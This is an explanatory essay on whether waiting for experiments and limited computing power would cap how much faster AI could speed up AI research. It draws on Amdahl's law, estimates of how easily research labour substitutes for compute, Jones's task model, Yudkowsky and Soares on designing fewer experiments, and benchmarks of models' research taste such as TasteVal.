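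It is uncertain how much extra thinking can improve research taste. One commenter on *Slow corporations* expected harsh diminishing returns from thinking longer about which experiment to run, because researchers acquire taste mostly by seeing how experiments turn out. Aschenbrenner tells a story that fits this view, in which an intern at a leading AI company kept proposing experiments and a senior researcher kept saying they were unnecessary, having seen enough similar ones to predict the results. Aschenbrenner expects AI to develop better intuition than any person by studying every experiment a company has ever run. A fast model could read those records very quickly, but they contain only the experiments that people thought worth running.

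## What faster researchers still have to wait for

Researchers who think 50 times as fast won't finish their projects 50 times sooner if they also have to wait for experiments. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much the waiting costs. Suppose waiting takes up a share w of a project's time and nobody can shorten it. If everything else runs S times as fast, then

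overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/S)

If researchers think 50 times faster, a project that was 10% waiting runs about 8.5 times faster, and one that was 30% waiting runs about 3.2 times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | 10 times the speed | 50 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

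If waiting takes up 10% of a one-year project, researchers who think 50 times as fast finish the other 47 weeks of work in less than a week. The five weeks of waiting remain, and to the researchers they feel like five years. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would save only another six days.

The law assumes that a project needs the same experiments however fast the researchers think. Fast researchers can work on other projects while they wait, which raises their throughput but doesn't make any one result arrive sooner. They could also spend those five years planning a better experiment, and much of the disagreement is about how much that would help.

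### Waits in AI research

The updates in a training run have to happen in order, so more chips can shorten the run only up to a point, and faster researchers can't shorten it at all. If each design depends on the results of the previous month-long run, a team can test only 12 designs a year.

In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five AI company researchers imagined having 30 fast copies of each colleague, and most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. For small experiments, writing the code usually takes longer than running it, so faster programmers could test many more ideas. But small tests can mislead. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

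Experiments use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's total in 2024, and that the other 90% went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

Some research also depends on the physical world. One of the five researchers pointed out that robotics is short of real-world data, and that work on protein folding and fusion reactors needs such data to check progress. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* went through 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks.

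### How far thinking can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, progress reaches a ceiling however much labour a company adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they looked at how much each company increased its computing power per employee. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for chips.

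Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, since these experiments need more chips as the models grow. It gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct record of how much computing power went into research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies research used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap is very large. The assumption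 also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Epoch AI had no reliable estimate of σ for AI, so it looked at other industries. In US manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI argues that a value this low would stop any acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold.

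Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the standard formula

pace of progress = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where C is computing power and L is research labour, both relative to today, α is the weight on computing power, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. When σ is 0.5 and C stays at 1, this is Amdahl's law, with α as the share of time spent waiting. The table keeps computing power fixed and sets α to 0.5, as Davidson does.

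| σ | Pace with 50 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 4.9 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 5.8 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Across that range, 50 times the labour makes progress 5 to 7 times faster, and the ceiling matters only after labour has grown enormously. He therefore expects a shortage of computing power to have little effect early in a takeoff, though it could have a large effect later.

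He gives several reasons to doubt that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, so applying them to a million-fold change is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or smarter ones. Over longer periods, companies adapt how they work to suit whatever resource they have most of, and fast-thinking AIs might do this in weeks. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given ability.

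Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments at that scale. This is good evidence against the objection that progress is strictly limited by the number of experiments on the largest models, which more efficient algorithms don't increase. But total computing power rose enormously over the same period, so researchers may have relied on smaller experiments, which a fixed stock of chips would also limit.

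The ceilings also depend heavily on α. With σ at 0.83, the ceiling is 100,000 when α is 0.1, 32 when α is 0.5, and 7.6 when α is two-thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend in proportion to what each input adds, α may be closer to two-thirds, although the rest of the cost covers more than experiments.

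Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also holds computing power constant. It concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change of approach. Tadepalli estimates a 49% chance of accelerating progress, but his model leaves out limits on experiments, so the estimate would be lower if those limits turned out to be tight.

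### Jones's model of research tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks, some done by people and others by machines. In his model, poor performance on one task holds back the whole project, and a parameter θ sets how severely. His main example uses θ = −1, which combines the tasks as Amdahl's law does. An earlier study he co-wrote found a median θ of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, though it compared different people rather than different machines.

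About a third of US spending on research and development goes on things other than labour. Jones calls these machines, a category that includes microscopes and buildings. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, those tasks would no longer slow a project down, and it would go 1.5 times as fast. The team could also move a third of its budget to the remaining tasks, which would speed the project up by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast in total. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, even infinitely capable AI makes the project just 1.44 times as fast.

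The second factor of 1.5 applies only where spending more money speeds up the work. A larger budget can pay for more laboratory staff, but it can't shorten a series of training runs that each depend on the last. Amdahl's law is a better guide to waits like this because it leaves out the second factor.

AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks that people do now. If people keep a share h of their current tasks and machines become infinitely productive at everything else, the pace rises by

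(1.5 / h)²

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum increase in pace |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones applies this to a scenario from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which millions of AI geniuses work at 10 to 100 times human speed. With θ at −1, these AIs could not make research ten times as fast if people still had to do more than about half of the tasks they do now. Jones also notes that a large regression that would take a lifetime by hand takes a computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as much.

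The limits are much looser in fields where the work is nearly all thinking, and Jones gives pure mathematics and software design as examples. AI research includes a lot of software design, but researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether a new design works.

### Fewer and more informative experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this objection on the page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait, and compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. By Amdahl's law, a car ten times as fast as the horse makes the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

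Their main reply is that good thinkers need fewer tests. A researcher may realise that existing observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or combine several experiments in one and separate the results afterwards. If a few theories remain plausible, an engineer can sometimes build a device that works whichever is true. People already plan more when testing is harder. Programmers test constantly because it is easy, while the designers of space probes plan for a long time and fit as many experiments as possible on each probe.

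Some of these methods need only speed. A one-day test seems to take almost three years to someone who thinks 1,000 times faster, so it makes sense to plan every test as carefully as a space probe. Others need better ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein, whose general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before the eclipse observations of 1919 tested it on new data. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than 50 years, so they had plenty of time to think about it, but they lacked Einstein's new way of representing gravity.

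The saving in their example of people working around delays is also fairly modest. Improved methods and equipment let the Human Genome Project finish two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, a saving of about 13%.

Amdahl's law shows why quality matters so much here. Suppose better judgement cuts the waiting to 1/q of what it was. The speed-up is then

1 / (w/q + (1 − w)/S)

If a project done at human speed spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments, researchers who think 50 times faster than humans would finish it 3.2 times faster. Raising their thinking speed to 1,000 times human speed would increase that speed-up only to 3.3, while keeping it at 50 and halving the number of experiments needed would increase it to 6.1.

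### Measuring how well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use experiments. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful prompts. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, which was the same for every attempt, did the programming. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours of computation, running one experiment at a time.

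Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On tasks where it beat the expert's final score, its efficiency was 40 hours divided by the time it took to reach that score. Because the experiments ran one after another, this ratio directly measures how much waiting better choices can save. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

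They also tested whether more thinking improves the choice of experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 used computing power more efficiently at higher reasoning settings. In one version, it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often predicted results, decided when it would abandon an experiment, and searched more of the literature. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the same model at its ordinary maximum setting, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. A faster model could do this extra thinking without delaying the project, so speed can probably make experiments somewhat better. The gain is small compared with progress from newer models, which at the current rate would match it in about six weeks.

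The tasks were easier than real research in one important way, because the models quickly got an accurate score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from chance variation. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no newly invented methods. The experts' submissions didn't contain any either, so the tasks may not have required one.

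TasteVal gave the models their research problems, and other tests suggest that models are worse at choosing problems for themselves:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers later published. The proposals matched the broad directions of research but not the specific approaches, although an unusual proposal isn't necessarily a bad one.
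- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

These differences matter for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes models get better at choosing problems as fast as at choosing experiments.

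Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. From engineers' reports, they estimate that the actual increase is about 9%, though it has been rising recently. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that better experiments could close this gap in a fully automated company. The gap would be much harder to close if a third of research spending still went to people.

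### More code, but few more releases

Programmers can code much faster without releasing proportionally more software. According to MIT Sloan, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

If coding became 2.8 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that about 64% of the work behind a release was something other than coding, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing. Even instant coding would then make releases only 56% more frequent. This rough estimate assumes that the extra code was as useful as the rest, but some of it may have gone into features that nobody needed.

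In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The software figures fit this view, since code is much easier to check than a decision about what to build.

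Their argument applies less directly to an AI company that automates its own research. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought such a company could gain a lot from better coordination, because executives in human companies can't keep up with all the information they need, and some teams pursue goals of doubtful value. But the company's customers would still need time to test its products and change their own ways of working.
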